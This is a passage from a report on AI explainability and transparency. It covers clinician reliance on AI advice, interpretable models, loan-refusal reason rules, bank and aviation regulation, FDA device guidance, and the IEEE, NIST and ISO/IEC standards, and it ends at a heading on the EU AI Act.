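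Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians followed the advice more often, but ten people are too few to generalise from. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not.

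People can also trust a good system too little. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, therefore makes calibrated reliance the goal, meaning that clinicians accept, check or reject advice according to how reliable it is. An explanation that only makes users more sceptical would not achieve this.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes that need separate explanations. In her view, no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and could be used in its place. An explanation that is right in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

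Rudin says that readable models are usually not much less accurate than others when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs. Her main example is a model with three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The long COMPAS questionnaire is also likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one error.

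Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

Schnurr, Lundberg and Lee, and Krishna and colleagues all maintain that complex models are often more accurate. They and Rudin are partly discussing different kinds of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, the kind of data most lenders have. But it still rests on a few examples and on her own experience, in which she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

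Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may struggle to profit from a model that anyone can copy. She considers the extra work worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences.

Readable models don't guarantee good oversight either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes. Post hoc explanations can help find faults, as the newsgroup example showed. Rudin herself says that even an explanation would have exposed a hospital model that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. These examples support using explanations as a tool for developers, a more modest role than justifying decisions to the people they affect.

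Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The weaker proposal seems well suited to certification. An assessor could check a bank's reported figures by rerunning both models on the same past loans, and the bank would have to show what it gained by using a model that its officers can't read.

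### Which properties an assessor could test

The experiments suggest four tests that an explanation could pass or fail, once someone sets a threshold:

| Property | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Explain the same output many times, with new random samples and tiny changes to the inputs, and count how often the main reason stays the same. | The reason may be wrong every time. |
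| Dependence on the model | Scramble the model's weights and check that the explanation changes. | The explanation may still misdescribe the real model. |
| Faithfulness under deletion | Replace the inputs named as important with reference values, and check that the output changes more than when other inputs are replaced. | The reference values may be a poor choice. |
| Users' error detection | Give users some outputs known to be wrong, with explanations for half of the users, and compare how many errors each half catches. | Users may miss other kinds of error. |

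A stability test should keep the model fixed. If the bank retrains the network between runs, a change in the explanation's main reason may accurately reflect a change in the network.

The deletion test is easy to run on the loan formula. Replacing the applicant's income with this year's average of 6 raises her score from 8 to 14, while replacing her history with the average of 4 raises it only to 10, so the explanation that names income passes. But with the averages for people accepted in earlier years, replacing income gives 12 and replacing history gives 16, so the explanation that names history also passes. The test can catch an explanation that contradicts the model, but it can't show which reference group to use. The standard has to specify the group in advance.

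Deleting inputs can also create unrealistic applications, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a network's response to those may mean little. A stricter version of the test retrains the model without the deleted inputs. Krishna and colleagues point out that an outside assessor often lacks the access to do this.

Testing users is the most direct check and probably the most expensive. Even with 457 clinicians, the confidence interval for the benefit of heatmaps was almost 10 points wide. A cheaper addition is to test whether users notice false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) includes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If loan officers did equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the bank could hardly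 claim that the reasons helped them.

No test can yet establish that an explanation gives a neural network's actual reasons for a particular decision. Such a test would need an independent record of those reasons, which Krishna and colleagues note is typically unavailable in real applications. Researchers can instead build an artificial model whose reasons they know, as Slack's group did, and check whether an explanation method finds them. A good result would be evidence for the method, but the method might still fail on the bank's own network.

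## Rules for banks, aircraft and medical devices

Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and medical regulators were checking complicated technology long before model cards existed. No test yet shows why a neural network reached a decision, so each has had to accept other evidence. US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and bank supervisors look for independent checks on the model. Europe's aviation regulator proposes separate explanations for engineers and crews. The US regulator of medical devices relies mostly on performance tests and clear labels.

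### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It must notify her of the decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be the principal ones and must be factors the lender actually scored. For example, under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender that refuses an applicant because her car is too old must disclose "age of automobile", even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

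In effect, this makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank whose network relied on an applicant's postcode can't write "income too low" just because it sounds more reasonable. But the rule does much less to ensure that applicants understand the decision. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The applicant who scored 8 could lawfully receive a letter that gives her reason as "income", and not learn how much more income she needed.

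The commentary's suggested methods for choosing reasons start from the applicant's score on each factor. The loan formula has such scores, but a neural network doesn't, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. A bank that uses a network needs a method like SHAP to divide the result among the inputs, and its letters will be only as accurate as that method. An examiner can easily check that a stated reason is one of the model's inputs, but checking that it was a principal reason is much harder.

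In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The bureau withdrew that circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), in May 2025. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular from May 2026 with the same message. Liput gives its number as 2026-03, which may be an error because it is so close to the old number. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

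The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most important, in force since 21 July, removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule through a policy that harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. A gap in refusal rates between groups is now weaker evidence under the federal rule, so the reasons lenders give individuals are relatively more important.

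States can also enforce the duty. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, while denying that it had broken any law. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an applicant chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some inputs that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, and employees who couldn't find the real reason picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that failed, an employee with no insight into the lending model had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

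The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but that the officer never received any certifications. An auditor who read only this requirement would not have known whether staff followed it.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year, list each model's parameters and training data, and keep records of algorithmic decisions for four years. It must also store each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction. With those records, an auditor could rerun an old decision, alter the input named in the refusal letter, and see whether the score changed.

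### Independent checks on a bank's models

Bank supervisors worry about the whole model, not just its refusal of one applicant, because a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. From 2011, their main guidance was known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Under it, banks were to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. People with no stake in the model were to validate it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened.

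On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps both the three parts of validation and "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Its passage on documentation is weaker. It presents good records as helpful for continuity and for tracking recommendations, but drops the requirement that someone unfamiliar with the model be able to understand it from the documentation.

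The new guidance mentions interpretability only as an option. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, a bank might use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". It could therefore satisfy this part of the guidance by comparing its neural network's predictions with those of a second network, without anyone understanding either. If the second model were interpretable, the comparison would be close to Rudin's proposal that organisations report how well interpretable methods perform on the same problem.

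The Federal Reserve states that the model risk management guidance for banks is not enforceable and that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

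The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so the original loan formula may fall outside it, depending on how the bank chose the weights. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance covers an ordinary neural network that scores applications, but it would not cover a language model that the bank used instead to read each application and recommend a decision.

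Banks still have to manage the risks of the excluded systems under the general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

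On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the closest thing to federal guidance on generative AI, a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. It suggests that banks classify systems by the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

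According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider explainability as one factor in this classification. The framework states that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it creates no new requirements and leaves the bank's legal obligations unchanged. The older duty to give reasons therefore protects a refused applicant more firmly than anything supervisors have written about generative AI.

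### What engineers and pilots need to know

An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before its aircraft can carry passengers. Two non-binding concept papers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describe how it might assess machine learning. The first, from 2021, covered systems that assist people, and the second, from 2024, added systems that work in a team with people. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation by Brat, lists explainability as one of the first paper's main topics, alongside trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the learning process and safety risk mitigation.

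EASA's levels depend on how much authority the human keeps. A hypothetical system that uses a camera to find runways could fall at any of them:

| Level | What the system does | The human's authority | Runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Recommends continuing or abandoning the landing |
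| 2A | Carries out tasks as directed | Full | Flies the approach that the pilot chose |
| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks | Partial | Suggests another runway and agrees a plan with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with human safeguards | Limited | Lands by itself and alerts the pilot to problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Lands with nobody able to intervene |

The same neural network could find the runway in every row, but the rows differ in how much time and power the pilot has to correct a mistake. At level 1A, a pilot who can see the real runway may need little explanation of a misplaced outline. At level 2B, the pilot has to judge a suggestion and needs to know what it is based on.

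The concept papers separate explanations for engineers from those for crews. The first kind is for developers, certification staff and accident investigators. An applicant identifies who needs to understand the system, what each needs to know, and which methods will provide that information. The system also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its behaviour. For the runway finder, the evidence might include flight recordings and an analysis of which parts of an image influence its output. An assessor could pick a recorded error, perhaps one caused by glare on a wet surface, and ask the engineers to explain it.

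Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations that are clear, relevant to the decision, suitably detailed and timely. Thirty seconds before touchdown, a warning that the camera can't detect the runway edges is more useful than a list of Shapley values. Documents can describe what a display is meant to do, but simulator trials with crews are better evidence that it works, especially if the system is sometimes wrong.

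In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal keeps the classification by authority and adds the effect on safety as a criterion. Some objectives apply from level 1 and others only from level 2.

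Slides EASA presented that month show that it moved the risk of over-reliance from ethics, where the concept papers had put it, to the part on human factors. That seems sensible, given that heatmaps did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model. A crew could understand every explanation and still trust the system too much, so an assessor needs to test understanding and over-reliance separately.

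EASA's AI proposal doesn't yet bind aircraft makers. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reports that EASA opened the proposal to three months of consultation and planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

### Labels and files for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its partners ask for less information about how a model works. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, a maker should tell the relevant people about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning the basis for its results. A maker can therefore count as transparent even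 if nobody can describe the device's logic. The principles use "explainability" only to mean how well a person can understand that logic once someone explains it.

In January 2025 the FDA followed with draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit before selling them. The submission should describe the device, provide evidence of its performance and include a plan for managing risks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the guidance also advises that labels clearly explain to users what the AI does, what its limits are and how to use it.

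FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* also has an appendix on usability evaluation and an example of a model card. Another appendix shows how to include such a card in the public summary of a 510(k) submission, in which a maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An FDA reviewer can compare the card with the maker's test results and request further results, whereas on Hugging Face nobody has to check a model card before a model goes online.

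A good label might help clinicians more than an explanation of each result. The pneumonia model whose heatmaps highlighted bones was biased by age, and many clinicians missed the clue. A label would have warned them directly that the model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. But the maker would have to have tested for the fault, and busy clinicians would have to remember the label, and neither is certain.

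The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it plans to publish if resources permit. Even a final version would be nonbinding, although a maker that ignored its recommendations would risk a slower review.

### How the three fields compare

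Banking needs two rows in a comparison, because the duty to an applicant and the supervision of a model work so differently:

| Field | Who must understand | What they must understand | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals | The applicant | The main factors behind the refusal, but not how they counted | The lender, then regulators and state attorneys general | Legal action, a settlement or a penalty |
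| US bank models | Validators and users in the bank | The model's design, assumptions and limits | The bank's own independent experts, then examiners | Nothing for departing from the guidance alone; action if the bank is unsafe or breaks the law |
| EU aviation (proposed) | Engineers and investigators; crews | Why the system behaves as it does; whether to rely on an output now | EASA | EASA can withhold approval |
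| US medical devices (draft guidance) | FDA reviewers; clinicians and patients | The device's purpose, performance and limits, and its logic when available | The FDA | The FDA can ask for more evidence or refuse to authorise the device |

Only the bank rules in the first row give the person affected by a decision a legal right to reasons. EASA and the FDA examine a system before it goes into service, but no regulator approves a bank's explanation method before the bank sends its first refusal letters. Earnest's alleged errors came to light in an investigation, after applicants had received the letters.

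### Whether performance evidence is enough

The FDA regulates devices much as it regulates drugs. To win approval, a drug company has to show in well-controlled trials that its product is safe and effective, but not how it works. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If patients can reasonably take a drug whose mechanism is unknown, perhaps they can also accept a diagnosis from a model that nobody can interpret, provided trials show that the model is accurate.

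A regulator who had to choose between a good trial and a plausible explanation should choose the trial, because a convincing mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasoning that these often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. Explanations of AI can mislead in a similar way. In one case, SHAP explanations gave harmless reasons for decisions that a classifier had based on race.

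But a trial shows only how a product performs in conditions like those of the trial. This matters less for a drug, because next year's tablets will contain the same chemical and human biology will hardly have changed. A bank's network may change when the bank next retrains it, and the bank's customers may change even if the network does not.

Suppose that people who applied at a branch used to repay more often than those who applied online, and that the network learned to favour them. It does well on the bank's 2,000 past loans. Then the bank closes its branches, everyone applies online, and the network starts refusing reliable borrowers. Retesting it on the old loans would not reveal the problem. Someone who could interpret the network would have noticed that it used the place of application and could have warned the bank before the closures. Rudin describes a real case of the same problem,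 in which a hospital model relied on the word "portable".

Readable models fail in new conditions too. If inflation doubled every income, the applicant with income 3 would have income 6, and her score would rise from 8 to 14. The bank would lend to her although she was no better off. But a loan officer could foresee this from the formula and raise the cut-off. With a network, the bank would probably discover the problem only after its results got worse.

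That delay matters more in some fields than in others. A hospital can often check a model's diagnosis against later tests within days. A bank may wait years to see whether borrowers repay, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Approval based on performance alone is therefore easier to defend for a diagnostic device that the hospital keeps monitoring than for a lending model. Drug regulators also supplement trials by limiting the approved uses on the label and collecting reports of harm after approval.

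For a neural network, testing under deliberately varied conditions is a better safeguard than requiring a post hoc explanation, which can't remove the problem because it may miss the input that will cause trouble. For instance, an assessor could change every branch application in the bank's past loan records to an online one and count how many decisions changed.

Even if a bank monitored its model perfectly, it would still owe a refused applicant the reasons for its decision. The CFPB, in the Federal Register (2024), describes refusal notices as a tool to prevent and identify discrimination. They also give the applicant a chance to spot a mistake. If the bank recorded her income as 3 when it was 5, the formula would have worked correctly on the wrong number, and she could not discover the error from any figure for the model's accuracy. With a letter that gave "income" as the reason, she would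 at least know where to look.

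## International standards on explainability and transparency

The rules for banks, aircraft and medical devices each apply to one industry. Since 2021, ISO and IEC, the engineers' association IEEE, and NIST have published texts on explanation and transparency for all kinds of AI systems. Most of these texts define terms, classify methods and give advice. Only IEEE 7001 sets requirements that a system can fail, and its minimum is low.

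### Who writes the texts

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote on drafts. Luxembourg's AI committee, for example, has 28 delegates, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more.

IEEE drafts its standards in working groups of specialists. NIST is a US government research body that cannot issue fines, and its report on explainable AI is research, not a standard.

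An auditor can certify a system only against requirements. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) divides standards into those that set requirements and those that offer guidelines. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The type of document is a less reliable sign of whether it sets requirements. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard, but it may still contain requirements, while a full standard may contain only definitions. SC 42 has written certifiable requirements for how an organisation manages AI, in ISO/IEC 42001, but only guidance on explanations.

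### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE began work on its 7001 standard in December 2016 and published it in March 2022. The standard describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2022) and is free to read.

The draft standard that Winfield's group describes uses unusual definitions. It defines transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form meaningful to them, and explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

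The standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the draft scales, worded for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
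| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are independent, so a robot can reach level 4 without reaching level 3.

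The standard covers loan recommendation systems, and the loan model shows why this independence matters. Suppose the user is the loan officer and the bank lends to applicants who score above 10. At level 3, the officer could ask why the applicant was refused, and the system would report that her income contributed 6 points and her credit history 2, for a total of 8. At level 4, the officer could ask what would happen if her income were 5, and the system would report that she would score 12 and get the loan.

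With a neural network, answering "what if" (level 4) is easier than answering "why". The bank can run the network again on the altered application and report the result, which is certain to match what the network does. To answer "why", it needs a method such as SHAP, whose answer depends on the reference group and may mislead. Winfield's group ranked "what if" above "why" with robots in mind, and a robot can't rerun an encounter with a person who has fallen over.

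The refused applicant is harder to classify. She doesn't operate the system, so the bank might class her as a member of the public. The draft's levels for that group start with the system identifying itself as a machine, then add warnings and information about the data it collects, but none of these would tell her why the bank refused her.

### How an assessor checks a level

For each level, the assessor decides whether the required feature is demonstrably present. The draft doesn't specify how to build it. An assessor can easily confirm that a system has a "why" button, but that doesn't establish that the button's answers are true. The definition of transparency rules out false or deceptive information, so an unfaithful explanation should fail in principle, but the assessor needs a way to detect it.

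*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds this gap in the standard's own example, an assessment of a medical diagnosis system. The assessment records that users can ask "why" and "what if", but not how the system produces its explanations or how anyone could know that they match the actual reasons. The racially biased classifier that Slack's group disguised could pass such a check.

The minimum for compliance is also low. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the bank could comply by giving its loan officers a manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that this minimum may be enough only for some harmless uses. They say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that the supplier should instead state the level for every group, with evidence. In their example, a fictional robot teddy bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for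 the public and level 2 for the other three groups.

A company can also use the scales to set targets before it builds a system. In a second example, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot records which levels the robot will meet and why it doesn't need the higher ones, for instance because it has too few behaviours to need a "why" function. A bank that followed this example would have to write down its reasons for not offering explanations, and an auditor could challenge those reasons.

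### NIST's four principles

NIST's *Interagency or Internal Report 8312* (2021) proposes four principles for explainable AI:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

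A bank could satisfy the first principle with a letter that is both wrong and incomprehensible. The next two principles prevent this by requiring explanations to be meaningful and accurate. Checking that a system has a "why" button does not test explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness. Accuracy can conflict with meaningfulness, since a list of every calculation in a neural network would be accurate but useless to the applicant.

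The fourth principle, knowledge limits, concerns the system's behavior rather than statements about it. Suppose the bank's past borrowers had incomes between 1 and 12, and someone with an income of 40 applies. The formula would give a score above 80 and recommend the loan, although the bank has no evidence about such people. A system that followed the principle would pass the application to an officer. An assessor could test this by submitting unusual applications and counting how many the system scores instead of passing to an officer.

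The principles are a good list of properties for a certificate to cover, but they don't specify how many failures are acceptable or how well users must understand. Someone else would have to supply the tests and pass marks.

### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 contains

SC 42's technical specification on explainability, published in September 2025, is much more detailed. It has four main parts and costs 204 Swiss francs.

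The first part sets out what each of ten kinds of stakeholder wants from an explanation. The stakeholders include developers, users, auditors, regulators and the "AI subject", who in a lending case is the applicant. One person may want different things at different times. In an example from ISO/IEC, a judge needs a global explanation to decide whether to use a bail risk tool at all, and later needs a local one to know how reliable its score is in a particular case.

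The next part follows a system through eight stages, from inception to retirement. For development, testing and deployment, it separates work on the explanation tool from the use of explanations in work on the rest of the system. When the bank tests its network, for example, it should check whether the SHAP values are sound. It may also learn from them that the network favours people who apply at a branch. An auditor should ask for evidence that the explanations are sound before relying on what they show about the system.

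A third part classifies explanations by properties such as scope, completeness, depth, form (numeric, visual, textual or other) and the reader's expertise. For example, a refusal letter that gives "income" as the reason is local in scope, textual and far from complete.

The last part describes methods, most of which fall into four families:

| Family | How it works | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Study the system's errors, or remove a component and see what changes | Compare wrong refusals among younger and older applicants |
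| Post hoc methods | Explain an existing model, for one output or in general | Calculate SHAP values for one refusal |
| Inherently interpretable components | Build parts that people can read | Use the points formula |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design the system to work in steps, or to produce additional output such as a rationale | Have the system write a reason alongside each score |

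The specification distinguishes between processing that is based on a rationale and a reason written alongside the score, which may not be what produced the score.

The specification also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives outsiders access only to its outputs, while an opaque box is one that isn't inherently interpretable. The bank's formula is closed because its weights are secret, but it isn't opaque. If the bank publishes a neural network's parameters, the network is no longer closed but is still opaque. Because disclosure doesn't make an opaque system interpretable, a certificate should specify which of the two problems it addresses.

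In a late draft, the ISO/IEC annex on concerns and limitations lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, information overload, and risks to security and privacy. But the annex is informative, which in ISO and IEC texts means it contains no requirements.

### Whether anyone could be certified against TS 6254

The wording of the specification strongly suggests that it does not require any particular method. Its scope is to describe methods that "can be used" to meet stakeholders' objectives and to provide guidance on when they apply. The introduction calls the taxonomy and the list of methods non-exhaustive, so a bank could use an unlisted method without breaking any rule. The specification also doesn't set a minimum level of explainability.

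The document is meant to help companies comply with regulations. A bank could use it to choose an explainability method and describe that method to a regulator in standard terms. The regulator would still have to judge the result against the law.

Buyers of the ISO/IEC specification may think they can be certified against it. One web shop that sells it displays a "Get Certified" panel offering to connect readers with accredited certification bodies "for this standard", above sponsored listings for two certification bodies. The panel is probably general advertising, but a supplier who took it at face value could pay for a certificate even though the specification sets no requirements to certify against.

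### ISO/IEC 12792 and the contents of a transparency document

The specification on explainability leaves transparency to another SC 42 text, ISO/IEC 12792, which became a full international standard in 2025. A draft from ISO/IEC (2024) divides information about an AI system into four parts. For the loan formula, a document based on them might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | The bank's entry |
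|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs | A wrong refusal may push someone towards a costlier lender. |
| System | Purposes, limits, recommended and precluded uses, logging, performance, access to internal elements | Personal loans only. The bank lends above a score of 10. Auditors may see the weights. |
| Model | Type of technology, input features, algorithm, how the developer built it, correctness | Points score based on income and years of credit history. |
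| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | The bank's own past loans, with no repayment data on people it refused. |

The headings overlap with those of a model card, but separating the system from the model is an improvement. If the bank raised its cut-off from 10 to 12, it would refuse more people even though the formula stayed the same. That change belongs in the system part, and a reader who looked only at the model would miss it. The dataset part is self-contained, so a supplier can reuse it for every system that uses the same data.

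Shared headings would also make documents easier to compare. A bank choosing between two suppliers could ask both to use the ISO/IEC structure, avoiding the inconsistent section names that Mamirov's group found in model cards. The structure's heading on comparison with alternative systems would be a natural place to report, as Rudin proposes, how well an interpretable model performs on the same loans.

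However, none of the draft's headings is about explainability. The draft also says only that all four parts "can be considered" for a given system, so a supplier could leave out the comparison, or fill every part with vague text, without contradicting it. ISO/IEC intend the taxonomy to be a basis for standards specific to an industry, region or technology, and those could make particular entries compulsory.

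### Guidance on oversight and a possible IEEE standard

SC 42 is also writing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems and applies to organisations of every type. National bodies began voting on it in November 2025, and the German consultation ran until 16 February 2026. Portail Qualité still listed the text as under development in July. Because its title calls it guidance, an auditor probably won't be able to use it to certify a bank's loan officers as effective overseers.

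IEEE has two texts specifically on explainable AI. The first is IEEE 2894, a guide that the IEEE board approved in February 2024. According to IEEE, it defines types of explanation method, when each type is suitable, and how to evaluate their performance.

The second, IEEE's P2976, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, could be more important for certification. The unfinished standard would set mandatory requirements for a system "to be recognized as explainable" and distinguish partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones. The project's earlier title referred to clarity and interoperability in system design. In IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025), the committee backed the new title and an extension until 31 December 2027.

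If IEEE finishes the standard, a supplier could fail to meet it. Its value will depend on what it requires. Requiring explanations to pass a test of faithfulness would come much closer to certifying a property than requiring only that every system produce an explanation, which would have the same weakness as the "why" button.

### How much the texts agree

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues tested how far seven well-known documents agree on transparency, which matters to any supplier hoping to satisfy every standard with one transparency document. The seven include the AI Act, the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, an OECD framework, ISO/IEC's vocabulary of AI terms, and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics in system design.

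The researchers drew up 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to training data or names auditors as an audience. At least two researchers rated each document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each criterion, and a larger group settled disagreements.

A review of seven documents found that "no two documents share a completely compatible conception" of transparency. Under all seven, transparency should depend on the audience, but they often didn't define the audiences clearly. Only four explicitly named testing or auditing organisations, and only two clearly addressed regulators. The documents were more consistent about content. All seven covered code, models and training data, and all but IEEE 7000, which isn't specific to AI, covered explanations of particular outputs.

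The omission of auditors matters most for certification. A document written for users may leave out what an auditor needs to reproduce a test, such as the exact version of the model. But the comparison was a pilot study of hand-picked documents, and many of the ratings required judgement. It also left out ISO/IEC 12792, which was still a draft, so it can't show whether that standard's new taxonomy has reduced the disagreement.

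### Why most of the texts only advise

The drafters have good reasons to be cautious. ISO/IEC describe the field's terms as inconsistent and its methods as still emerging. The right explanation also depends on the audience, so a single requirement for explanations to judges, doctors and loan applicants would probably be either too vague to check or wrong for some of them.

Winfield's group chose to write requirements anyway, but found it hard to know what was practical to require, especially of neural networks. Where they couldn't foresee what people would want transparency for, they struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. Their definitions also had to be general enough to cover every autonomous system, yet precise enough to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a system complied.

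The main objection to the advisory texts is that they classify explanations but set no requirement that an organisation could fail to meet. One bank might give refused applicants only "income" as the reason, while another gives the full calculation and says what would change the result. Both could describe their letters correctly in the terms of TS 6254. Genovesi and colleagues make the related complaint that definitions and requirements often remain vague, and they call for criteria that people can put into practice.

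The objection is right about certification, but IEEE 7001 suggests that replacing advice with general requirements would not be enough. A requirement that covers every system tends to become a check that a feature exists. To test the quality of an explanation, a standard has to specify the audience, the decision and the pass mark, which is much easier within one industry. Winfield's group hoped for specialised versions of 7001, for vehicles or healthcare for example, but IEEE lists no other projects or standards from the same working group.

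A version for lenders could use the existing vocabulary to set a requirement that a bank could fail. It might require a refusal letter to name the input that would raise the applicant's score most if replaced with the average for people who only just passed. In the earlier example, those people had an average income of 3 and an average credit history of 5 years. Replacing the applicant's income would leave her score at 8, while replacing her credit history would raise it to 11. An assessor could work this out in a minute, and a letter that gave "income" as the reason would fail.

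## What the EU AI Act requires

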